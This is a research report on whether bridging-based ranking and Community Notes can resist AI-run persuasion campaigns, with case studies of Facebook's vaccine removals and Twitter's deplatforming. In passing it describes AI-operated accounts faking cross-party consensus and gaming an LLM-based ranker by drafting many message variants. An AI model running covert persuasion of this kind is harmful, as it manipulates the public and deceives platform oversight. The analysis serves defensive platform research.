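# Whether bridging-based ranking can limit AI-generated persuasion campaigns on polarised social networks

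## Removal, ranking and network structure as responses to manipulation

Bridging-based ranking orders posts on a social network by how well people receive them across groups that usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya, who studies the social effects of internet platforms, proposed it in 2022 as a remedy for political division. A newer question is whether it can also limit AI persuasion campaigns. These campaigns try to shift opinion while hiding that they are coordinated, and AI systems write their messages and often run their accounts. Division and manipulation are separate problems, since a platform could reduce quarrels among its users without making them harder to mislead.

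### How a feed orders posts

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of the method because the company has published much of its code. As X (2026) describes its "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A model then looks at what the user has liked, shared and replied to in the past, and predicts how likely that user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The score is a weighted sum:

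score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, replies and shares add to a post's score, while blocks, mutes and reports subtract from it. A final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts, and the highest-scoring posts that remain go to the top of the feed.

A post's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) rebuilt the 2023 version of X's ranking system, in which a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. If the model gives a friendly post a 2% chance of a reply, 4% of a retweet and 20% of a like, the post scores 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.41. An insult aimed at the other party might have a 6% chance of a reply, 4% of a retweet and only 8% of a like, for a score of 0.89. The insult scores more than twice as high, though fewer people would like it, because it draws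 more replies and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, the insult still scores higher, by 0.38 to 0.24.

Counting replies isn't necessarily a mistake. Li and Gao treat replies as more thoughtful than other reactions because they take reading and writing. They found that posts linking to low-credibility sites drew a smaller share of replies than other posts with the same total engagement (33.0% against 46.4%). But a reply count doesn't distinguish argument from abuse.

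Engagement ranking favoured hostile content on Twitter in early 2023. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked each of 806 users about the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47), and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, which counts against the defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want.

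A later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency. It used 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election, with a language model playing a fixed persona on each. Polarising posts made up 14.0% of the chronological feed, and their share was about a third higher in the algorithmic feed. The share of toxic posts was 3.9% in the chronological feed and 39.2% higher in the algorithmic one, with an increase of 80% for left-leaning accounts and no detectable change for right-leaning ones. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of a wider pool of posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025)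 examines the ranking rule more directly. In a simulation checked against experiments with human participants, giving more weight to engagement and personalisation made content consumed by people with extreme views more popular.

### Where a platform can intervene

The oldest response to manipulation is removal, in which the platform deletes a post or closes an account. A person or classifier must first decide that the post or account breaks a rule, and the reliability of that decision depends on the evidence. Removal also works poorly when a campaign has redundant pathways, meaning other routes by which the same message can reach the same audience if one closes.

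Ranking changes affect which posts people see first but remove none of them. A platform can make a post less prominent without proving that its claim is false or that the account behind it is fake. However, it cannot guarantee that nobody will see the post, since people can still search for it or open a link to it.

Structural interventions change who is connected to whom, or who sees whose posts, and again leave the posts alone. A platform might suggest accounts from the opposing camp or show fewer posts from sources that share the user's politics.

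On a live platform, ranking can have a lasting effect on the structure of the network. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 people completed the study. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following those accounts after they had switched the algorithm off. This is useful to a persuasion campaign, because a short period of visibility may win it a lasting audience.

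### What bridging-based ranking rewards

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) expands an argument from an earlier Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). Ovadya argues that because attention brings money and power, a feed that directs attention to divisive posts rewards politicians and journalists for producing them. A chronological feed removes that reward but favours whoever posts most. This is a concern when AI systems can write posts at almost no cost. Ovadya instead proposes giving attention to content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive subjects.

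In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) defined the idea more precisely. The goal is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, and a system is "bridging" to the degree that it does so. Because this effect cannot be computed directly, they proposed proxies. The most promising is diverse approval, which means that people who would normally disagree with an author approve of the author's post.

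In a hypothetical network of 80 Greens and 20 Blues, post A gets likes from 60 Greens and no Blues, while post B gets likes from 32 Greens and 10 Blues. A leads by total likes, 60 to 42. But if each post is scored by its approval rate in the party that likes it less, A scores zero and B, liked by 40% of Greens and 50% of Blues, scores 40% and ranks first. This is only one possible rule, but it shows how diverse approval differs from majority vote.

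Approval need not mean agreement, since a Blue reader may think a Green's argument is fair and remain a Blue. Bridging also differs from pushing the other side's posts at people, which can increase polarisation, according to evidence Ovadya cites. Early working examples of bridging included Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan that looks for statements supported across clusters of participants, and Twitter's Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes.

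Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that bridging-based ranking can also promote unhelpful content. Cat videos, for example, have broad appeal but do nothing for political discussion. More seriously, left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would score well, as would a falsehood that both camps like. Broad approval is some evidence of good faith, and perhaps of accuracy, but it is far from a reliable test of either.

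### Three kinds of signal

Bridging-based ranking relies on numerical inputs that Ovadya and Thorburn call signals. They distinguish signals a platform observes from those a model predicts, and also distinguish between patterns of reaction, survey answers and properties of the text. The systems researchers have since tested mostly use approval people have given, approval a model predicts, or features of the wording.

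Community Notes relies on actual ratings from users of X, who write and rate corrective notes. A note appears only if raters with differing views find it helpful. The result is meaningful only if the raters are separate people with their own opinions, the system correctly places them on one side or the other, usually by inference from their past behaviour, and enough people from both sides take part. An operator who runs accounts in both camps can undermine the first two conditions at once and produce a synthetic consensus, in which coordinated accounts look like independent people who agree. Timing is also a problem, because a new post has no ratings.

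A model can predict whether a post will appeal to both parties without waiting for users to vote. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X in which a language model judged whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". Because this method doesn't use votes, fake accounts can't manipulate the ranking by voting. But the model's predictions have to match what real Republicans and Democrats would say, on this week's controversy as well as last year's, even after authors start writing for the model. Somebody with access to a similar model could draft a hundred versions of a message and post the one that scores best. A platform could train its model on users' own ratings or survey answers, but then fake accounts among those users would contaminate the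 predictions too.

The same experiment also tried ranking by features of the text. Classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit, scored posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the feed moved high-scoring posts up. For this to work, the classifier must recognise curiosity in whatever language people are using, and posts with a curious tone must improve relations between the camps. Ovadya had pointed out that software often works worst in the languages of the places where ranking does most harm. The second condition is an assumption about people that no classifier can check. This looks like the signal most exposed to an AI campaign, since a language model can produce the desired tone on request, and a false claim phrased as a courteous question might rank highly.

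### Three measures of division

Researchers who report that an intervention "reduced polarisation" may mean any of several things.

Opinion segregation is the degree to which people in a network interact mainly with others who share their opinion. Analysts measure it with statistics such as homophily (how far people link to others like themselves) or modularity (how many links fall within groups compared with between them). Opinion polarisation is the spread, or variance, of opinions across the network, regardless of who interacts with whom. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people regard their own political side and how warmly they regard the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60.

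An example with six people shows that segregation, differences of opinion and feelings towards the other camp can change separately. Three people put their view of a policy at 2 on a ten-point scale, and three put it at 8. Each talks only to the other two in the same camp, so all six links are within camps. Replacing one link in each camp with a link between the camps can turn the network into a ring in which everyone still has two contacts. A third of the links now cross the divide, so segregation has fallen, but the opinions are unchanged, with a variance of 9, and nobody need feel any warmer towards the other camp. If the conversations then move the opinions to 4 and 6, the variance drops to 1, but all six may still rate their own side at 80 and the other at 20.

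Facebook has tried something close to the first step. Stray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run with Meta, in which the platform showed people less content from politically like-minded sources. What people saw became less segregated, but the researchers found no effect on polarisation.

### Division is not susceptibility

None of these numbers measures how easily somebody could change the minds of the people in the network. If a campaign persuaded everyone in the earlier ring of six of the same falsehood, so that every opinion landed on 9, the variance would be zero. By the measure of opinion polarisation, the network would be perfectly healthy, even though the manipulation had completely succeeded.

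The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found a milder version of this in real people. Among users who began on the chronological feed, those whom the researchers switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of opinions on policy and current events. They were, for instance, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Affective polarisation did not detectably change. X's feed was not a covert campaign, and the shift was small, but researchers using only a feeling thermometer would have missed it.

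Resistance to persuasion needs its own measure, and the natural one is the difference between how far opinions move with a campaign running and how far they move without one. Measuring this requires a real or simulated attack, which most studies of bridging don't include. Their participants are ordinary users, who don't usually study the ranking formula and rewrite their posts to suit it.

Ovadya and Thorburn expected people to use fake accounts to manipulate bridging algorithms, and they left open whether these algorithms would be easier or harder to game than the ones platforms already use. Good results with ordinary users can't settle this question, because the signal may have worked only while nobody had a reason to fake it. Tests need to show that a ranking rule or a change to network connections still limits a campaign's influence after the campaign's operators have learned how it works.

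## Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation, 2020 to 2022

A large part of the case for alternatives to removing misinformation is that removal works poorly, and Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation is a well-documented example. From late 2020, Facebook deleted false claims about vaccines and closed accounts that kept making them. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of anti-vaccine posts fell sharply, but found no overall fall in engagement, the total of likes, comments, shares and other reactions those posts received.

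### What Facebook removed

In March 2019 Facebook began ranking anti-vaccine posts lower in news feeds and search results and banned anti-vaccine advertisements. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Vaccine misinformation blocked by Facebook policy* describes research that found fewer interactions with vaccine misinformation as a result. Facebook turned to removal on 18 November 2020, when it closed Stop Mandatory Vaccination, a page with more than 360,000 members. On 3 December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly posted them, and on 8 February 2021 it extended the policy to misinformation about any vaccine.

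These rules left much misleading content up. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024) obtained about twenty internal studies from Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta removed false claims that could contribute to imminent physical harm, but only labelled and demoted other falsehoods, and a post that gave a true fact without its context could stay up. A few people wrote much of the material that discouraged vaccination. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content viewed. Meta was also slow to act against prominent offenders. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, named twelve people it held responsible for most anti-vaccine content. Nearly two months passed before Meta told journalists that it had started removing accounts linked to them.

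### What happened to posts and engagement

Broniatowski and colleagues used a comparative interrupted time series. This method fits a statistical model to data from before a policy and projects the trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Researchers compare this projection with what did happen. They repeat these steps for a group that the policy didn't target, to account for events that affect both groups, such as news of a vaccine trial.

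The sample was public, English-language pages and groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a Facebook page, while any member can post in a group. On 15 November 2020 the researchers identified 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, and 92 anti-vaccine and 8 pro-vaccine groups. They fitted the trend to the previous year's posts and followed the same pages and groups until 28 February 2022, covering about 710,000 posts in all. The table shows actual posts and engagement as a percentage of the projected trend, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

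| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 49% (45–53) | 73% (28–190) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 72% (67–76) | 78% (69–88) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 32% (27–38) | 133% (105–169) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 115% (92–145) | 109% (97–123) |

Posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 49% of the trend, but posts on pro-vaccine pages also fell, to 72%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 68%, so the policies may account for a drop of about a third. The same calculation for groups gives 28%, a drop of 72%.

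The engagement result for pages is weak evidence, because its interval of 28% to 190% is compatible with either a steep fall or a near doubling. The result for groups is stronger. Their engagement was a third above the trend and 122% of the level expected from the pro-vaccine groups, with an interval of 94% to 156%. A substantial fall is therefore unlikely, although the comparison depends on only eight pro-vaccine groups. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence, since it doesn't show how many people saw a post or changed their minds.

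*Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier preprint of the study, reported that posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 29% of earlier levels and engagement to 23%. According to the abstract, both "recovered over the subsequent six months", but the recovery was only partial. Both were growing again, and the researchers projected that posts would need 121 weeks to return fully and engagement 49 weeks. The preprint used simpler trend lines and covered only February to August 2021. The published version covers November 2020 to February 2022 and uses a model that accounts for how each week's activity depends on the previous week's. It reports that posts on anti-vaccine pages halved, with no detectable change in engagement, and these figures should replace the earlier ones.

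The remaining content on Facebook was, if anything, less accurate. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post discussed severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41% above the trend. George Washington University's statement *Facebook's design makes it unable to control misinformation* (2023) notes that claims about side effects were often too new to fact-check in time. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, platforms with looser rules, roughly tripled in both pages and groups.

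By the end of the study, Facebook had also removed 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and 3 of the 8 pro-vaccine groups. Engagement on pro-vaccine pages was 30% of its earlier level in the preprint but 78% of trend in the published version, so the drop was probably smaller than it first looked. Some of the decline in posts may also have had nothing to do with removal, because the method can't distinguish a policy that affects both sides from an outside event that does. Even so, mistaken removals are a real drawback of judging posts one by one.

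### Why closing some routes was not enough

Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the failure to Facebook's structure, which gave motivated users several ways to reach the same material. Pages linked to one another, so a follower of one could easily find the next. Pages could also run groups, and groups could post the same link at nearly the same time, so copies remained if Facebook deleted one. News feeds gave more prominence to posts that drew reactions.

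Facebook's removals damaged this network. Among anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post linked to another such page fell to 30% of the level expected from the trend, and the odds of near-simultaneous link-sharing fell to 41%. But the pages remained connected, and new groups reconnected clusters that the removals had separated. In the preprint, 13 of 15 new anti-vaccine groups belonged to a network that shared links near-simultaneously.

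People also seem to have kept looking for the material. The study's simulation of the network matched events best when removals in it moved demand to the surviving pages and groups instead of reducing it. A model can fit for the wrong reasons, but a second sample of anti-vaccine groups, collected in July 2021, also had engagement close to the level before the policy.

A simple calculation shows how redundant pathways protect a campaign. Suppose each route has a probability p of reaching a particular person. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of n routes reaches that person is

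P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five routes has a probability p = 0.3 of showing a person the message, the chance that they see it at least once is P = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. If the platform closes two routes, P falls to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66. Closing 40% of the routes cuts the expected number of times the person sees the message by 40%, from 1.5 to 0.9, but reduces the chance of seeing it at least once by only about a fifth. The platform would have to close four of the five routes to bring that chance down to 0.30.

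The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that whether one reaches a person does not change the probability that another does. This is unlikely to hold on Facebook, where someone who follows one anti-vaccine page is more likely to follow a second. In the extreme case, all five routes reach the same 30% of people, and closing two does not change who sees the message. The calculation also assumes that closing some routes does not affect the others. If followers of the closed pages move to the remaining ones and raise each route's probability from 0.3 to 0.45, then P = 1 − 0.55³ = 0.83, and the campaign has the same reach as before the closures.

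A simpler explanation for some of what happened is that Facebook didn't remove enough. By February 2022 it had closed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups, less than a third of each. The study is good evidence that partial removal can fail where demand is strong, but it can't show what would have happened if Facebook had closed nearly all the pages and groups, or had moved early against the few accounts that produced so much of the content.

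Lowering posts in the feed has an advantage over closing accounts because one ranking rule can reduce reach through many routes at once. If it halved p on all five routes, P would fall to 0.56. But people adapt to ranking rules too. In September 2020 Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in ranking posts. The odds of an angry reaction on anti-vaccine pages then fell to about half the level expected from the trend, while the odds of other reactions, which still counted, rose to 143% of their expected level. Broniatowski and colleagues interpret this as users working around the change, although reaction counts alone can't establish users' intentions.

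Johns, Booth and colleagues found clearer signs of evasion in *It's too easy to get around Facebook's content policies*, a study of 18 Australian far-right and anti-vaccination accounts that regularly shared misinformation. As Facebook demoted and labelled such material, the median account's performance declined, but a few accounts did so well that the average rose. Their followers used code words and a syringe emoji in place of "vaccine", and put links to other sites in the comments. Demotion that depends on recognising forbidden content therefore has some of the same weaknesses as removal.

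### Twitter's removals after 6 January 2021

The main contrary evidence comes from Twitter's response to the attack on the US Capitol. Within days of the attack, Twitter closed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, including Donald Trump's. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed more than 500,000 active users and found less misinformation afterwards. Part of the reduction came from people who had followed the banned accounts and were still on Twitter.

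*Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024) describes a study that matched Twitter accounts to voter registrations to confirm that they belonged to real people, and counted their links to sites known for misinformation. Followers of the removed accounts had shared such links more often than the rest of the panel before the bans, but shared them less often afterwards. The number of people in the most prolific 0.1% of misinformation sharers, about 600 before the bans, fell by more than half. The number of users sharing QAnon material fell from around 650 to 200 in two weeks, partly because many left Twitter of their own accord.

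McCabe and colleagues could not determine how much of the decline was due to the bans, because the bans coincided with the attack and its aftermath. In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), the content-moderation researcher Manoel Ribeiro calls the study methodologically strong but warns that an increase in misinformation on other platforms may have offset the fall on Twitter. Research on banned influencers gives some reason to doubt that migration to other platforms cancels out the effect of bans. According to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures*, a study of 101 influencers found that, a year after a ban, attention to them was down 64% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia.

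The Twitter and Facebook results differ partly because the platforms intervened differently. Twitter closed a large number of accounts almost at once, while Facebook removed posts and accounts over many months. Much of the misinformation on Twitter also concerned an election that was about to be settled, whereas interest in vaccines grew as governments offered them to more people. Finally, McCabe and colleagues looked at a much shorter period after the intervention.

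The length of the study seems to matter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the January bans using more than 400 million tweets running to December 2022. The bans coincided with a sharp and lasting fall in the share of vaccine tweets that came from the community of accounts that had included Trump's. But from March 2021 other right-wing communities produced a much larger share than earlier trends predicted, and their tweets drew more retweets per follower. The share from communities sceptical of vaccines rose from roughly 25% before Twitter's policies to 60% by the end of 2022. The researchers don't claim that the bans caused this growth, and a share can rise simply because the other side loses interest. Still, someone who tracked only the banned accounts and their community would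 have judged the bans a success.

These researchers argue that Twitter should be harder to moderate than Facebook, because any account can share any other's posts and information has more routes around a closed account. If they are right, network structure can't explain why removal looked more successful on Twitter. The speed of the bans, the subject and the shorter measurement period are more plausible explanations.

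The bans also affected polarisation, but not in the same way as misinformation. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to. Liberals and conservatives on Twitter moved further apart immediately after the bans, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar accounts on Reddit didn't follow this pattern. A platform that judged the bans by polarisation in January 2021 would have called them a failure, even though misinformation was falling at the time.

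Both cases differ from AI persuasion campaigns in ways that may change how well removal works. People ran Facebook's anti-vaccine pages, and many of their readers wanted the material enough to search for it after a removal. A covert campaign often has to reach people who never asked for its messages and are unlikely to follow it when the platform closes an account, so removal should be more effective. But a banned influencer loses a name and a following that took years to build, while an operator with AI-run accounts may lose very little. If the operator in the example replaces the two closed routes with two equally good ones, the chance of reaching each person returns to 0.83 even if no reader searches for the material.

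## How Community Notes finds agreement across opposing groups

Community Notes leaves misleading posts up on X and adds a correction when raters with differing views find it helpful. Facebook and TikTok have since adopted the same core algorithm, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

The Community Notes algorithm scores the corrections attached to posts, but not the posts themselves. Evidence that the system works is therefore evidence that cross-party approval can pick out good corrections. It doesn't show what would happen if a platform ranked a whole feed the same way.

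### From ratings to a published note

To join Community Notes, a user needs an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). New contributors start by rating others' notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

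The obvious way to choose notes is to count votes. An early version of the system recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, a large enough group with one outlook can publish whatever it likes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement based on matrix factorisation, a technique that film services use to predict what a viewer will enjoy from what that viewer and others have already rated. It predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

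predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score)

In symbols, for rater u and note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The global average μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency iᵤ is how much more generous a particular rater is than the rest. The viewpoint scores fᵤ and fₙ place raters and notes on a single axis that runs from negative to positive. The product of these two scores is positive when the rater and note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The helpfulness score iₙ measures the approval that neither generosity nor a shared outlook explains. Community Notes uses this score rather than the predicted rating, which a film service would use to make recommendations.

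Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It has only the ratings, and it searches for the set of scores that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ [ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λ_f(fᵤ² + fₙ²) ]

The sum runs over every rating contributors have given. The first term is the squared gap between the actual and predicted ratings. The other two are penalties, known as regularisation, which keep scores close to zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. Wojcik and colleagues set λᵢ at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03. Because the penalty on helpfulness is weighted five times as heavily as the penalty on viewpoint, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can and raises the helpfulness score only for approval that viewpoint doesn't explain.

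According to Truong and colleagues, the basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.40 and its viewpoint score is within 0.5 of zero. The 2022 version labelled notes with a helpfulness score of −0.08 or lower "not helpful" and left notes with scores in between at "needs more ratings".

That version also ran the calculation twice. The first run used notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least ten notes, and gave each note a provisional label. Before the second run, the system dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, report in *Gaming Consensus* that X has since added other safeguards, including one that looks for groups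 of accounts that rate together.

### Why extra supporters on one side don't help

Suppose the global average is 0.3, every rater has zero leniency and there are no penalties. Ten raters have a viewpoint score of −1 and ten have a score of +1. All ten at +1 rate note A as 1, and all ten at −1 rate it as 0. The scores that fit these ratings must satisfy two equations:

0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1

0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0

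Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2iₙ = 1, so Note A has a helpfulness score of 0.2 and a viewpoint score of 0.5, and it doesn't appear. Note B averages 0.9 from the raters at +1 and 0.8 from those at −1. The same arithmetic gives it a helpfulness score of 0.55 and a viewpoint score of 0.05, so it appears.

Now a hundred more people at +1 arrive and rate note A as 1.

| | Average rating | Helpfulness score | Viewpoint score | Appears? |
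|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Note A with 100 more supporters at +1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |

With 92% of its ratings "helpful", note A would now pass the old 84% rule. But the model already predicted a rating of exactly 1 from anybody at +1, so the new ratings match its prediction and the helpfulness score doesn't change. This is the main reason to expect bridging to resist campaigns that rely on large numbers of accounts. A thousand accounts on one side of an argument have no more effect than ten. To publish note A, a campaign would have to raise the average rating among people at −1 from 0 to above 0.4.

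The penalties stop the algorithm from treating a lack of ratings from one side as approval. Suppose ten people at +1 rate a note as 1 and nobody at −1 rates it. Any helpfulness and viewpoint scores that add up to 0.7 fit these ratings perfectly. Without penalties, the helpfulness score could therefore be 0.7, which would publish the note. With penalties of 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.03 on viewpoint, the best fit is a helpfulness score of 0.11 and a viewpoint score of 0.57.

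All of this assumes that raters' viewpoint scores are fixed. The real algorithm estimates them from past ratings, so an account can acquire a particular viewpoint score by rating as someone with that viewpoint would. Selvam and colleagues show that coordinated accounts could exploit this to produce a synthetic consensus.

### Do the scores match real divisions?

The viewpoint score is a statistical pattern in ratings, and it need not correspond to politics. Twitter developed the system in the United States, where a single left–right axis describes most political argument fairly well. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked whether the score corresponds to politics in other countries. They ran the algorithm on all of the about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings X had published by March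 2025, and compared the results with an independent estimate of users' politics based on which members of parliament each account followed.

In all 13 countries with enough data, including Japan, Brazil, Poland and Israel, the algorithm's axis matched the main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero on this axis, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. So "raters with differing views" roughly means people who disagree about politics.

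Wojcik and colleagues tested whether matrix factorisation chooses better notes than counting votes does. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. Notes selected by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41% for notes selected by matrix factorisation. Republicans in particular found the matrix factorisation notes more helpful, by about 10 percentage points.

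The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to choose among eight algorithms, and the top result in such a comparison tends to be partly due to chance. A second survey in April 2022, with new notes and 15,935 people, found a 26% reduction, although it included some notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter. The effect was similar for both parties, but nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans. Approval from volunteer raters across the axis doesn't guarantee equal approval among the public.

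### What happens to a post after a note appears

People share a post less once it carries a note. In a randomised test on Twitter, users who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts that carried them. In a 2025 study, Slaughter and colleagues found that posts spread less widely and through shorter chains of sharing after a note appeared. Mohammadi and colleagues cover both studies in their review of the research.

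The largest estimate comes from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They collected 237,677 posts with a note proposed between October 2022 and June 2024, and counted reposts minute by minute over each post's first 36 hours. They paired posts whose notes appeared with similar posts whose notes never did, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time of the note. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The reduction was 38.6% in the first hour and had reached 68.2% by the twelfth. The odds that users deleted their posts also roughly doubled once a note appeared.

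The two grohad followed the same trend before the notes appeared, which supports a causal reading. However, when a correction wins support from both sides, journalists and people in the replies may be debunking the post at the same time, and matching on follower counts and topics can't rule that out. The randomised test doesn't have this problem, so its smaller figure is a safer guide to a note's effect on an individual reader. The two figures also measure different things. A reader who doesn't repost also keeps the post from their followers, so a modest effect on each person can add up to a larger one on total reposts.

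Notes do less to improve relations between the camps. Replies to a post contain 13.2% more anger and 16.0% more moral outrage after a note appears, according to work that Mohammadi and colleagues review, and the effect is stronger for political posts. Even a correction that both sides support can provoke hostility. On the report's two questions, there is some evidence that Community Notes makes people harder to mislead, but none so far that it makes them less divided.

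### Most of the audience has already gone

Chuai and colleagues found that notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. Within 6.25 hours, a post had already received half of the reposts it would get in its first 36 hours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found an only slightly shorter median delay of 15 hours and 17 minutes for notes that succeeded between January and March 2025.

Notes reduce a post's total spread much less when they arrive late. Renault and colleagues, also cited in Mohammadi's review, found that notes cut reposts nearly in half but arrived, on average, when a post had already reached about 80% of its audience. Halving the spread over the remaining 20% reduces the total by about a tenth. If the note had arrived when the post had reached half of its audience, the reduction would have been a quarter.

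The delay probably also explains why two findings about notes seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chuai's team has published one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by about 61% and another in which they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. These can both be true if notes sharply reduce sharing once they appear, but appear too late and on too few posts to change overall engagement.

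Writing and rating notes both take time. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later then took longer to win approval and won it less often. Perhaps raters lose interest once a post stops circulating.

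By contrast, ordinary users respond very quickly. One study in Mohammadi's review found that 99.3% of misleading posts had drawn a reply debunking them within two hours. Community Notes takes longer because its algorithm has to establish that people who usually disagree accept a particular correction, and it can't do this until enough of them have rated the correction.

### Most notes never appear

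Selvam and colleagues report that of the 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025, 7.9% had "helpful" status, 4.0% had "not helpful" status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. The total includes notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which X doesn't intend to publish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti excluded those notes and found that X published 11.97% of the rest.

Many notes are wrong, badly written or duplicates of a better one, so a low figure isn't a failure in itself. The more important measure is how many good notes the system holds back, but researchers can't measure that directly from real data because nobody has an independent score for every note. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters, so that they knew which notes were helpful. When each of 2,000 honest raters rated each of 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones.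 When they made the ratings as sparse as they are on X, where most people rate only a few notes, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency.

These percentages depend on how the researchers simulated people's behaviour, and they used the basic algorithm without all of X's later additions. But nobody in these simulations was cheating or coordinating, so the method itself caused the loss of notes. With few ratings, the algorithm can't distinguish a good note from one that happened to reach a few generous raters who share its outlook, and the penalties favour the second explanation.

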